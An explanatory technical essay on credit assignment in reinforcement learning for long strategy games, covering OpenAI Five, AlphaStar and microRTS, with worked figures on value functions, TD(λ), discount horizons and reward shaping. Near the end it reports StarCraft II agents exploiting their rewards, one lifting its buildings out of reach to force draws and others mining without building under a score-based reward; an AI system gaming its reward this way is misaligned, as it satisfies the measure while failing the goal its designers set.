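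Before any heroes were chosen, the Radiant side of the map had a predicted 54% chance of winning if it picked first and 53% if it picked second. In the first game against the world champions, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick.

These estimates describe matches in which both teams play like OpenAI Five. It rated the hero Earthshaker low, for example, because it had trouble with one of the hero's abilities. The champions also chose Riki, whom humans play very differently than OpenAI Five does. OpenAI Five won the match, but one game isn't enough to tell whether the 65.1% estimate was accurate.

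OpenAI Five's playing style shows that the importance of an early lead depends on who is playing. Early in training, it preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. When it gained an early advantage, it often won in under 20 minutes. But if the enemy avoided early fights, it fell far behind, could not recover, and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions attacked when they were well ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind. Berner and colleagues base this account on comments from human players, and caution that the style is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by the extra rewards used in training.

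The same network also updated its prediction during play. In the first game against the champions, the estimate dropped at about minute five, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95% at about minute 18, when OpenAI Five killed three of the human team's heroes in a row.

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) ran the recording of this game through versions of the agent from different stages of a second training run. Earlier versions gave less confident predictions, and later ones came close to those of the agent that had played the match. They also trained small networks to read upcoming events from the agent's memory, and found signs that it planned attacks on particular buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead. That is short for a 45-minute match, though the method gave little weight to events more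 than about two minutes away.

### What a value function can learn about the opening

OpenAI Five's win prediction was trained much like a value function. Training split each match into pieces of about 34 seconds. For the last piece, the target was the actual result. For every earlier piece, it was the network's own prediction at the end of that piece, a method called temporal-difference learning. A 45-minute match has about 80 pieces, so the result has to pass back through nearly 80 predictions to reach the opening.

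Even a perfect value function helps little when the game is close. The policy gradient method scales each push by $G - v$. For a win-loss reward without draws, the variance of this difference is

$$1 - v^2$$

so a value function reduces the noise only where it can tell that one side is ahead. The table gives the variance for several chances of winning:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Value for the favourite | Remaining variance |
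|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 82% | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

A value function trained on human replays would also make the error described above, because it would attribute wins to an early lead when they came from the stronger player's skill. Self-play against an identical copy avoids this, but the values hold only for the way that agent plays. The early OpenAI Five, for example, couldn't recover from falling behind, so a low value for being behind was accurate for that version.

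At minute two of an evenly matched StarCraft game, the value is close to zero even if a player has just paused worker production, although the resulting disadvantage grows over the following minutes.

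## Why does a single result at the end teach early decisions so slowly?

While the value function sits close to zero, as it does during the opening, the final result is almost the only evidence about the first decisions. The policy gradient for a ten-minute game adds up one push for each of about 1,680 decisions. With a win-loss reward $z$ and no discount, the return equals $z$ at every one of them, as *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning from recorded StarCraft II games, also points out. The sum is therefore

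$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{1680} (z - v(s_t))\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

While the game is even, a win gives the same credit to ordering an extra worker as to an idle camera movement. The value estimate $v(s_t)$ later moves away from zero, but it depends only on the position, so it can't separate a good action from a bad one the agent might have taken there. A discount factor below 1 would shrink the updates for early actions without separating the good ones from the bad.

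On average the method still favours the better action, but the question is how many games that takes.

### Counting the games

Suppose a new opening raises the win rate from 50% to 52%. A researcher plays $n$ games with each opening and compares the results. The typical error in the difference between the two win rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{n}}$$

The usual standard for such a test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and demands an 80% chance of finding a real effect. To meet it, the true difference has to be 2.8 times the typical error. Solving for $n$ gives

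$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.4996}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

games of each kind. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the games.

Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained a StarCraft II agent on one machine that played 100 full games in about four minutes. At that speed the comparison would take this long:

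| Win rate with the old and new opening | Games of each kind | Time for both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 31 minutes |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2 hours |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 13 hours |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 52 hours |

These figures assume the agent tries both openings equally often. If it plays the new one in only one game out of twenty, distinguishing 50% from 52% takes about 103,000 games in total instead of 19,600.

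Large projects can partly make up for this slow learning by processing many games quickly. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's learner processed about 50,000 decisions a second and used each decision twice, which is roughly 15 new ten-minute games a second. At that rate, 19,600 games would take about 20 minutes.

A learning agent takes a small step after each batch of games instead of running a significance test. Steps that are slightly favourable on average add up, but the agent still needs about as many games as the test would. Suppose a single number in the network controls the choice between the two openings, and the policy starts by choosing each with equal probability. Each game moves that number by about half a step, in a direction that depends on which opening the agent played and whether it won. The average movement towards the better opening is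 a hundredth of a step. After 2,500 games, the accumulated drift and noise are both about 25 steps, so there is still a 16% chance that the policy has moved the wrong way. After 19,600 games, the drift is 2.8 times the noise, the same ratio that the test requires.

In that example, the number that controls the opening plays no part in later decisions. In a real network, the same parameters serve many decisions, and each decision adds its own random push. If one parameter influenced all 1,680 decisions equally strongly, the noise on it would be $\sqrt{1680} \approx 41$ times as large, and the drift would need 1,680 times as many games, about 4.2 million, to catch up. Real networks fall between these extremes because an opening position looks quite different from a late one and activates different parts of the network.

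### Learning values from whole games

Subtracting the value removes part of this noise, but the agent has to learn the value function from the same games.

One way to learn from the final result is to train the agent's estimate of each position's value towards it, which reinforcement learning researchers call the Monte Carlo method. Its targets are unbiased, meaning that their average over many games from a given position approaches that position's true value under the agent's current strategy.

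Each target is very noisy, however. From an even position, it is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The extra worker in the earlier example gives an advantage of only 0.02, and the agent would need 2,500 games from the same even position to bring the typical error of the average down to that size. Exact positions in StarCraft practically never recur, so the network has to pool similar ones, which may hide the difference of one worker. In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues explain that when the game or the policy involves chance, the estimate has to average over all possible futures, and the number of positions that a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

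### Learning values from the next prediction

One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids this noise by training the value of each position towards the predicted value of the next. Two positions a third of a second apart usually have almost the same value, so the target hardly fluctuates. However, the effect of the game's result spreads back only one decision at a time.

Suppose an agent follows the same path through 1,680 positions and wins every game, and a table stores a separate value for each position, starting at zero. After each game, the last position's value moves a tenth of the way towards 1, the reward for winning, and every other value moves a tenth of the way towards the value its successor had before the update. The first game changes only the last position's value. After $n$ games, the value of a position $k$ steps from the end equals the chance of getting at least $k$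 heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The first position's value therefore takes about 16,800 games to get halfway to its correct value of 1. The Monte Carlo method would move it a tenth of the way after one game.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result, that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. The same table shows one way this can happen. If each value is the plain average of all its past targets, the step size shrinks as $1/n$, and after $n$ games the final result has moved back only about $\ln n$ steps. Reaching a position 20 steps from the end takes hundreds of millions of games.

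A neural network doesn't keep a separate value for each position, and it can train on the same game many times, so in practice the result moves back through the game faster. But a network also makes errors, and one-step TD copies each error into the position before it. If every link adds an independent error of about 0.001, the errors typically add up to 0.04 over 1,680 links, which is as large as the advantage of an opening that lifts the win rate from 50% to 52%. If the errors instead all have the same sign, they add up to 1.68, which is more than the gap between an even game and a certain win.

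### Compromises between the two

An $n$-step return trains the value of a position towards the rewards from the next $n$ decisions plus the predicted value after them. With $n = 40$, the result of a ten-minute game passes through 42 links instead of 1,680. If each link adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total is only about 0.04. But the target then contains the noise of 40 decisions instead of one. OpenAI Five makes this kind of compromise by training on pieces of about 34 seconds.

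TD($\lambda$) blends all these lengths. Define the surprise at each decision as the change in the predicted value:

$$\delta_t = v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

At the last decision, the actual result $z$ takes the place of $v(s_{t+1})$. The estimated advantage of an action is then a weighted sum of the surprises that follow it:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

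With $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate surprise counts, which is one-step TD. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out and leave $z - v(s_t)$, the full return. In between, a surprise $k$ decisions later has weight $\lambda^k$:

| $\lambda$ | 50 decisions later | 300 decisions later | 1,680 decisions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0000002 | practically 0 |
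| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.9995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

When the trace-decay parameter λ is 0.8, a common textbook value, an event 18 seconds after an action has almost no direct influence on the credit that action receives. This wouldn't matter if the value function were accurate, because its prediction would rise as soon as the agent ordered a useful worker. But the value function must first learn to respond to a single worker, and it learns this from the same weak signal.

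Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, had this problem with an agent that made one decision every two seconds, about 300 per game. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a common default, the result reached the opening with a weight of about 0.05, and the agent's performance sometimes deteriorated during training. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9995 increased the weight to 0.86, made learning faster and steadier, and made the deterioration rare. These results came from games against the built-in computer players, so they show that $\lambda$ matters for games of this length, but not which value is best against opponents that learn.

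Liu and colleagues also compared a reward that only distinguishes wins from other results with one that also separates draws from losses. The second worked better because an agent too weak to win could still learn to defend its base and hold out for a draw.

### What happens as the chain gets longer

The best measurements of how these errors grow come from outside strategy games, where researchers can change a task's length and keep everything else fixed. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a "combination lock", a line of positions in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They varied the length from 256 to 4,096 positions and compared a one-step learner with one that used 64-step returns. Both learned from recorded data that covered every position evenly, so exploration did not affect the comparison.

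The one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's as the lock got longer. Its predictions were also much further from the true values, with larger errors at positions further from the end. Yet the two learners had similar TD errors, meaning that each one's predictions fitted its own training targets about equally well. Someone training an agent on a long game therefore can't detect this problem from the TD error, which is the quantity that training minimises. Larger networks and smaller learning rates helped the one-step learner little or not at all.

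Park and colleagues built the lock to explain their results on four simulated robot tasks, each with up to a billion recorded steps. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, moving a set of cubes into place, and a network 35 times larger didn't master it either. Switching one method from one-step to $n$-step returns, with the same network, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Their best method also shortened the chain of decisions with a two-level policy, but it still didn't master all four tasks.

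Longer returns are not always better. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to cross a giant maze, a task of thousands of steps where only reaching the goal counts as success. One-step TD never solved any of the five versions. Four-step returns succeeded 38.4% of the time, but 64-step returns only 6.1%. The likely reason is that the training data came from a humanoid wandering through the maze. Most 64-step stretches led somewhere unhelpful, and a long return counts all the later wandering against the first step.

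Their own method instead uses long stretches to set limits on its predictions. The best possible play from a position can't do worse, on average, than any recorded sequence of actions followed by best play. If a predicted value falls below what a recording achieved, the method pushes the prediction up. If a later value is so high that it would make an earlier position better than best play allows, the method pushes the later value down. With 64-step stretches, it succeeded 75.7% of the time. The upper limit also kept the predictions from growing far too high. Rewards in this maze are never positive, so no true value can exceed zero, but in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average prediction rose above zero and eventually passed 900.

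The rule holds only on average, so a lucky recording can push a value too high. Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the actions on other tasks, and their method still matched or beat one-step TD at every noise level. In StarCraft, much of the luck comes from an opponent's hidden choices, a different kind of noise.

Two other recent papers caution against this approach. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that a fixed longer step steadies learning on long tasks but hides critical short-range decisions, and gives an example in which a three-step return keeps the agent from finding the best behaviour. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy from the data.

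None of these experiments used a strategy game, and the evidence from StarCraft II is less clear. The agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained in 2017 learned from stretches of up to 40 decisions. They made 600 million decisions in total, which is at least 119,000 games, since games were limited to 30 minutes. But the agents trained on the win-loss reward never won, so a better method of assigning credit would have had no wins to work with.

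The practice tasks come closer to isolating delay. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo et al., 2018) gave agents a network better suited to reasoning about relations between units. The agents scored higher than a Grandmaster on four of the seven tasks, three of them short fights. On CollectMineralsAndGas, which rewards investing in extra workers, the best agent averaged 5,055, about a third below the Grandmaster's 7,566. Delay is a plausible cause of that gap, though the task also demands more kinds of action than a fight does.

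### A good opening needs a good late game

Even if the agent could measure every value without noise or compounding errors, it might still learn the wrong opening, because extra workers are only as valuable as what the agent later does with the minerals they gather.

A game with two stages makes this concrete. In the first, the agent chooses an economic opening with many workers or a balanced one with fewer workers and some early units. In the second, it either spends its minerals well, with probability $s$, or wastes them. Let the chances of winning be:

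| Opening | Spends well later | Wastes its minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 70% | 35% |
| Balanced | 55% | 45% |

The economic opening's win rate depends more on how well the agent spends. If the agent spends well in a fraction $s$ of games, it wins $0.35 + 0.35s$ of games with the economic opening and $0.45 + 0.10s$ with the balanced one. These rates are equal at $s = 0.4$. A beginner that spends well in 10% of games wins 38.5% with the economic opening and 46% with the balanced one, so the policy gradient correctly pushes it away from building workers. An agent that spends well in 90% of games wins 66.5% with the economic opening and 54% with the balanced one, so the gradient pushes it toward building workers.

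More games don't help the beginner. They only make it surer that workers are a mistake, which for the beginner they are.

Learning the first lesson also slows learning of the second. Raising $s$ by ten percentage points adds 3.5 points to the win rate after an economic opening but only 1 point after a balanced one. If the agent plays the economic opening in half its games, the increase adds 2.25 points overall. If it has already learned to play that opening in only one game out of twenty, the increase adds 1.1 points, and detecting it takes about four times as many games. AlphaStar's designers describe the same problem with aircraft.

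Q-learning, the family of methods that Abraham and colleagues work with, partly avoids this problem. It trains each value towards the best next action it knows of instead of the action the policy would usually take. Once an agent has seen enough good spending to recognise it, it can credit the workers that made that spending possible, even if it still spends badly most of the time.

Pang and colleagues' agent shows this dependence in StarCraft II itself. One network ran the base, and a separate part handled combat. The team tested three versions of the combat part: a fixed script that attacked a series of positions, a learned network, and a mixture of the two. Against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, the script won 78% of games, the learned network 66% and the mixture 93%. Against the third-weakest, they won 94%, 45% and 99%. At the levels where the learned network did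 badly, many of its games ended in draws because it failed to find the enemy's last hidden buildings. With a win-loss reward, every decision in those games, including a sound opening, earns 0 instead of +1. The three agents may also have differed in how well they ran their bases, so the gaps only roughly measure the effect of combat skill.

Training both networks at once sometimes made learning unstable at the higher difficulty levels. Each network learns as if the others were a fixed part of the game, so when the combat network changes, the base network's estimates of how good its own decisions are go out of date. Pang and colleagues got steadier progress by updating the networks in turn, but this took more games.

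### Opponents that change

In self-play the opponent also changes, which changes the value of each opening. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an early version of the system, describes this over 14 days of training. At first, agents in the league favoured risky rushes with Photon Cannons (defensive towers) or Dark Templars (cloaked attackers). As other agents learned to beat these rushes, different strategies replaced them, including one that built more workers than usual on a base. An agent that judged the worker-heavy opening by its early results could easily have dropped it.

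Suppose this opening wins 30% of games against rushes and 60% against everything else, while a safer opening wins 50% against both. If half of opponents rush, the opening with extra workers wins 45% of games and looks like a mistake. If only a tenth rush, it wins 57%. DeepMind gives no win rates for individual openings, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from opponents learning to stop rushes and how much from agents getting better at using a large economy.

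Old games therefore lose their value as evidence. By the noise calculation, the agent needs 19,600 games to tell an opening that wins 50% of the time from one that wins 52%. On Pang and colleagues' machine, those games would span 196 rounds of training, and the agent's parameters change after each round. If the opening's advantage falls steadily from +2 points to −2 points over that time, its average advantage over all the games is zero.

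## How far ahead does the agent have to look?

Designers often reduce the noise in the return by setting the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an estimation choice when the real goal, such as winning, is undiscounted. The agent's estimates become steadier, but they are estimates of a different goal. In a strategy game the difference can be large, because the investments that snowball take minutes to produce a benefit.

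### Horizon and half-life

A reward that arrives $k$ decisions from now counts for $\gamma^k$. Over an endless game these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, as if the agent counted that many decisions in full and ignored the rest. Multiplying by the game time between decisions, $\Delta t$, gives the horizon:

$$H = \frac{\Delta t}{1-\gamma}$$

A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its face value. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half, is a little shorter:

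$$t_{1/2} = \Delta t\,\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma} \approx 0.69\,H$$

OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions a second, so $\Delta t$ is 0.133 seconds. In its 2018 training run, OpenAI raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The two numbers look almost the same, but the half-life grows from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Suppose the agent wins at minute 10. At minute 1 the win is 540 seconds away, or 4,050 decisions, and its weight is

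$$0.998^{4050} \approx 0.0003 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.9997^{4050} \approx 0.30$$

The other rows of the table show horizons that OpenAI Five used at different times.

| $\gamma$ | Horizon | Half-life | Weight at minute 1 of a win at minute 10 | Weight at the start of a win at minute 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 0.0003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99926 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.05 | 0.0000003 |
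| 0.99963 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.22 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.53 | 0.04 |

An agent's half-life in seconds depends on both its discount factor and the time between its decisions. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which introduces a training environment based on a mobile battle game, uses a discount factor of 0.997 and has about the same half-life as OpenAI Five, 46 seconds, because its agent acts less often. A StarCraft II agent that acts every eight frames would have a half-life of two minutes with 0.998, but only 25 seconds with 0.99, a common default. Even 25 seconds is long by the standards of earlier research. OpenAI notes that the longest half-life in the original paper on PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five uses, was half a second.

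### What a discount changes

If the only reward comes at the end and every game has the same length, discounting doesn't change which action is best, because it multiplies the advantage of every action at a given moment by the same factor. The noise in the return shrinks by that factor too, so an opening decision, considered alone, takes no more games to learn than it would without discounting.

The trouble comes from parts of the training that don't shrink. Most systems add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, so that the agent continues to explore. In OpenAI Five this bonus had a weight of 0.01 at first. Suppose an agent chooses between two openings whose expected results differ by $d$, and the bonus has weight $c$. Its policy settles where the pull towards the better opening balances the bonus, at the probability

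$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/c}}$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, openings that win 50% and 52% of games have expected results of 0 and 0.04. Without a discount, the agent learns to play the better one 98% of the time. If discounting reduces the weight of the final result to 0.30, this falls to 77%. At a weight of 0.0003 it is 50.03%, and training on more games doesn't help. Rescaling the rewards changes the exact figures, but it also enlarges the late-game signals, so the opening's signal stays just as small relative to them.

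When games vary in length, discounting can change which action is best. Suppose a rush wins 55% of games, and an economic opening wins 60% but takes ten minutes longer. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, their undiscounted values are 0.10 and 0.20. With $\gamma = 0.9997$ at OpenAI Five's decision rate, the extra ten minutes multiply the second value by 0.26, which leaves 0.05, and the agent learns to rush. The economic opening would have to win 69% of games to match the rush. With a horizon of 14 minutes, the two values are nearly equal.

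The effect reverses for an agent that expects to lose. A late loss carries a smaller penalty than an early one, so the agent learns to drag the game out.

Intermediate rewards bring a bias towards quick income. Suppose an agent earns reward for every mineral it spends on its army, at the moment it spends it. Use the growth model from earlier, in which each mineral of economy earns $r$ per second, the payback time $1/r$ is one minute, and the battle comes at minute five. A mineral of economy bought at time $t$ pays for army units until the battle at time $T$, but the agent discounts those units. Buying economy is better only while

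$$rH\left(1-e^{-(T-t)/H}\right) > 1$$

The left side can never exceed $rH$, so an agent whose horizon is no longer than the payback time never invests at all.

| Horizon | Stops investing at | Army at minute five |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds or less | 0:00 | 5 times $x_0$ |
| 67 seconds | 2:26 | 29 times $x_0$ |
| 3 minutes | 3:47 | 53 times $x_0$ |
| no discount | 4:00 | 55 times $x_0$ |

A three-minute horizon shrinks the agent's army very little here, whereas a 67-second horizon shrinks it by almost half. A StarCraft agent with the default discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of 36 seconds and would buy no workers. A second base can take more than three minutes to earn back its cost, so it needs an even longer horizon.

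OpenAI Five began training with a horizon of 60 seconds. The short horizon may have contributed to its early preference for group fights over gathering resources. However, Dota 2 has no workers to buy, and the model above doesn't describe its economy.

### Longer horizons in Dota 2

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training several times with different horizons, keeping one run at 180 seconds for comparison. They measured how often each new version beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest values they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though each further increase added less.

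"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. However, the agent also received rewards for gold, kills and buildings, so a longer horizon both let it connect actions with later events and raised the value of destroying a building in five minutes relative to collecting gold now. Either effect could have made the agent stronger. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning the opening from the final result. With a horizon of 12 minutes, a win at minute 45 still has a weight of only 0.02 at the start, and a separate run without the intermediate rewards learned much more slowly.

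The starting agent was already skilled, and Berner and colleagues chose it for that reason, since they expected long-range planning in strong agents but not in beginners. The noise in the return shows why this matters. If each decision's reward has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the discounted return is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 H}{2\,\Delta t}$$

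so it grows in proportion to the horizon. Going from 60 seconds to 14 minutes multiplies it by 14. A beginner in Dota 2 first has to learn things like how to kill a computer-controlled creature for gold, which pays within seconds. A longer horizon adds nothing to that signal, and without a good value function to absorb the noise, the beginner needs about 14 times as many attempts to learn the same lesson. A skilled agent has better predictions to subtract, and it plays the later minutes well enough to use an early advantage.

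This is a reason to start with a short horizon and lengthen it, as OpenAI did. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 seconds to 14 minutes over ten months. The second training run, called Rerun, started at three minutes and moved to six after about 20 days. It beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games without the planned increase to 14 minutes. Berner and colleagues list that increase among the changes that did not matter, but they also expected Rerun to improve further, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting. Both views are consistent with the diminishing returns in the experiment. Rerun also had the finished version of the training system from its first day, so its success can't be attributed to the horizon.

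OpenAI saw a sign of long-range learning in how its 2018 agent would give up gold to group together and attack towers, which takes time but gains control of the map. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the agent was only about as good as a median human player at last-hitting (landing the killing blow that earns the gold), so it had less income to give up than a professional would.

### Raising the discount during training

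The idea of a growing horizon is older than OpenAI Five. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Q-learning agent on Atari games and raised $\gamma$ after every 250,000 steps by the rule

$$1-\gamma_{k+1} = 0.98\,(1-\gamma_k)$$

which lengthens the horizon by about 2% each time. Over 20 million steps, the horizon grew from about 20 decisions to 100. The agent then scored higher on four of five games than one that had used the final discount throughout, and about the same on the fifth.

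Growing the horizon carries a risk that the average scores don't show. On Seaquest, two of the five runs with a growing horizon scored above 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, worse than any run with a fixed discount. François-Lavet and colleagues suggest that a low discount factor reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a poor strategy. A StarCraft agent could get stuck in a similar way if it learned to rush while its horizon was short and stopped trying economic openings before the horizon grew.

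They also found that scores fell badly when $\gamma$ kept rising past 0.99, because the agent's value estimates became far too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains agents to tune an optimisation program, also reports that larger discount factors help with long horizons but make learning less stable. OpenAI Five, however, trained successfully with $\gamma$ at 0.99984. One difference is that Q-learning trains towards the highest estimate among the next actions, which tends to be an overestimate, while OpenAI Five's method doesn't use this maximum.

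Wang and colleagues let the agent learn a separate discount for each situation. They adjust it until a one-step estimate agrees with a longer return, which they calculate with a separate reference discount. Choosing the discount that minimizes the TD error fails because the discount multiplies the prediction that the agent is learning to match, so the error can shrink just because the future counts for less. When they tried this, the learned discount became almost the same everywhere.

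On a simulated humanoid robot, this raised the average score from 5,371 to 6,908. Wang and colleagues report no tests on strategy games, where their limits on the discount, 0.9 to 0.999, would be restrictive. At OpenAI Five's decision rate, a discount of 0.999 gives a horizon of 133 seconds, shorter than the one the Dota 2 experiment started with. Ten uncertain positions in a row, each with a discount of 0.9, would cut the weight of everything after them to 0.35. An agent might well learn low discounts for the minutes before it has scouted its opponent, and then the opening would get even less credit for the result.

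### From two-second windows to plans over minutes

OpenAI Five's long horizon seems to conflict with its training on samples of 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play. The samples came from 34-second slices, which the machines sent for training while the match was still running. An earlier version waited for complete matches, but these could take two hours, and by then the policy had been updated thousands of times. Gradients from such old games were often useless or harmful.

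The value function connects a slice to the rest of the match. Each decision's surprise now includes any reward received as well as the change in the predicted value, and the discount lowers the weight of a surprise $k$ decisions later from $\lambda^k$ to $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. OpenAI Five used $\lambda = 0.95$, so this weight falls to about a third within three seconds and almost to zero by the end of a slice. Each action therefore gets credit almost entirely for what happens in the next few seconds, including any rise in the predicted value.

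Suppose the team destroys a tower at minute 12. Early in training, only the attacks in the last few seconds earn credit. The value function then learns that five healthy heroes next to a weakened tower are in a good position. Its prediction now rises as soon as they gather, so the moves that bring them together also earn credit. Later it learns that a team with more gold and experience at minute 8 tends to win fights over towers. An action that gains the team gold at minute 8 then earns credit within seconds, even though the tower falls four minutes later.

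The discount determines how much of the tower's value remains as it is passed back through time. Over four minutes, 75% remains with a horizon of 14 minutes, 26% with three minutes and 2% with one. The same discount applies to errors that build up along a chain of predictions.

The network also has a memory, which it updates at every decision and carries through the whole match. Training adjusts how the network uses this memory only over spans of 2.1 seconds, so nothing directly teaches it to store a fact that will be useful several minutes later. For much of the game this doesn't matter, because the current position shows the results of earlier play. A StarCraft agent can likewise see its own workers, but it has to remember an enemy building it scouted two minutes ago.

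Raiman and colleagues found signs in this memory of attacks planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They trained small networks, called decoders, to output a number that is 1 just before the team destroys a given building and is multiplied by $1 - 1/900$ for each decision further back. The number is 0.78 at 30 seconds before the event, 0.47 at 90 seconds and 0.08 at five minutes. When a slice ended before the event, the decoders learned from their own later predictions, as the win prediction did. Training the decoders didn't change the agent, so whatever they found was already in its memory.

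Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. The decoders predicted the team's own attacks best at around version 10,000 of the agent, while their predictions of enemy attacks improved until the last version, 56,000. With later versions, they could also predict attacks earlier. In the first game against the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

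These results show that the memory contains information about coming events, but not that the agent is planning them. The decoders also predicted enemy attacks, which the agent can't have planned. Someone watching five heroes walk towards a tower could guess that they will attack it. Training the same decoders on the visible position alone would show how much the memory adds.

### No discount at all

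AlphaStar used no discount, which removed the need to choose a horizon. This suits a win-loss reward, because the value of a position stays between −1 and +1 however long the game lasts, and a win at minute 30 is worth as much as one at minute 6. With undiscounted rewards for gold or kills, the return and its noise would grow with the length of the game.

AlphaStar also started reinforcement learning as a competent player, after imitating human games, so its unlimited horizon met the condition that Berner and colleagues set for their experiment. Its games are much shorter than Dota 2 matches. Vinyals and colleagues report no comparison between different discounts, so it is unknown how much the unlimited horizon contributed to AlphaStar's strength.

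The best evidence that a long horizon and a competent start are not enough comes from microRTS, a small research game. Players gather resources, build units and fight as in StarCraft, but on a simple grid, and they give every unit its own order at every step. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to win the game's annual competition. The agent had a separate value function and discount for each type of reward, with a discount of 0.99 for a reward that covered activities such as gathering and building, and 0.999 for winning. The short horizon could teach basic skills while the long one accounted for the game's result.

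In later work, Goodfriend trained an agent to imitate Mayari, a scripted program that had won the 2021 competition, and then improved it with the win-loss reward alone. The discount factor was 0.999 on the smallest maps, 0.9996 on medium ones and 0.99983 on the largest. Games on the largest map averaged 3,500 steps, so a win at the end of an average game had a weight of 0.55 at the first step. With a discount factor of 0.999, the weight would have been 0.03.

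On maps up to 32 squares wide, the extra training mostly helped. On the largest, the imitating agent had won 40% of its games against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 winner. After 200 million more steps, those rates fell to 5% and 0%. Each rate comes from only 20 games, but the agent's win rate during training also fell, from 40–50% to 20%, before partly recovering.

Goodfriend says that sending every available unit to attack at once works well on all maps except the largest, where it seems better to build up forces first, which the agent struggled to learn. Besides the discount, $\lambda$ was an obstacle. At $\lambda = 0.9983$, the game's result reached the opening directly with a weight of only about 0.001, and the rest of the credit had to pass through the value function. Goodfriend also points to exploration, since the agent could try only a small fraction of the possible positions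 and actions on a map that large.

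## What happens when the agent is also paid for economy and combat?

Reward shaping shortens the wait for a reward by also rewarding the agent during the game, for instance for gathering minerals or destroying enemy buildings. In the first experiments on the full game of StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues compared the win-loss reward with the game's running score. Their agents played Terran against the easiest built-in Terran opponent on a map from the ranked ladder. The team ran each of three network designs 100 times with different training settings, for 600 million decisions per run. Games that reached 30 minutes counted as draws. No agent won a game with either reward.

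With the win-loss reward, the most successful agent learned to lift its buildings into the air, which Terran players can do, and move them out of the attackers' reach. The easy computer player then struggled to finish the game in 30 minutes, so the agent often got 0 for a draw instead of −1 for a loss. A draw is the best result for an agent that can't win, but once nearly every game is a draw, the agent has little to learn from. The return is 0, the value function correctly predicts 0, and so the push on every action, $G_t - v(s_t)$, is also 0.

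The score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, and all units and buildings that are alive or under construction. The agents' reward was the change in this score from one decision to the next. Most of them learned to keep their starting workers mining and built nothing else. The arithmetic of the score explains much of this:

| Event | Change in the agent's score |
|---|---|
| A worker delivers 5 minerals | +5 |
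| The agent trains a worker or marine for 50 minerals | 0 |
| The agent loses a marine | −50 |
| The agent kills an enemy marine | 0 |

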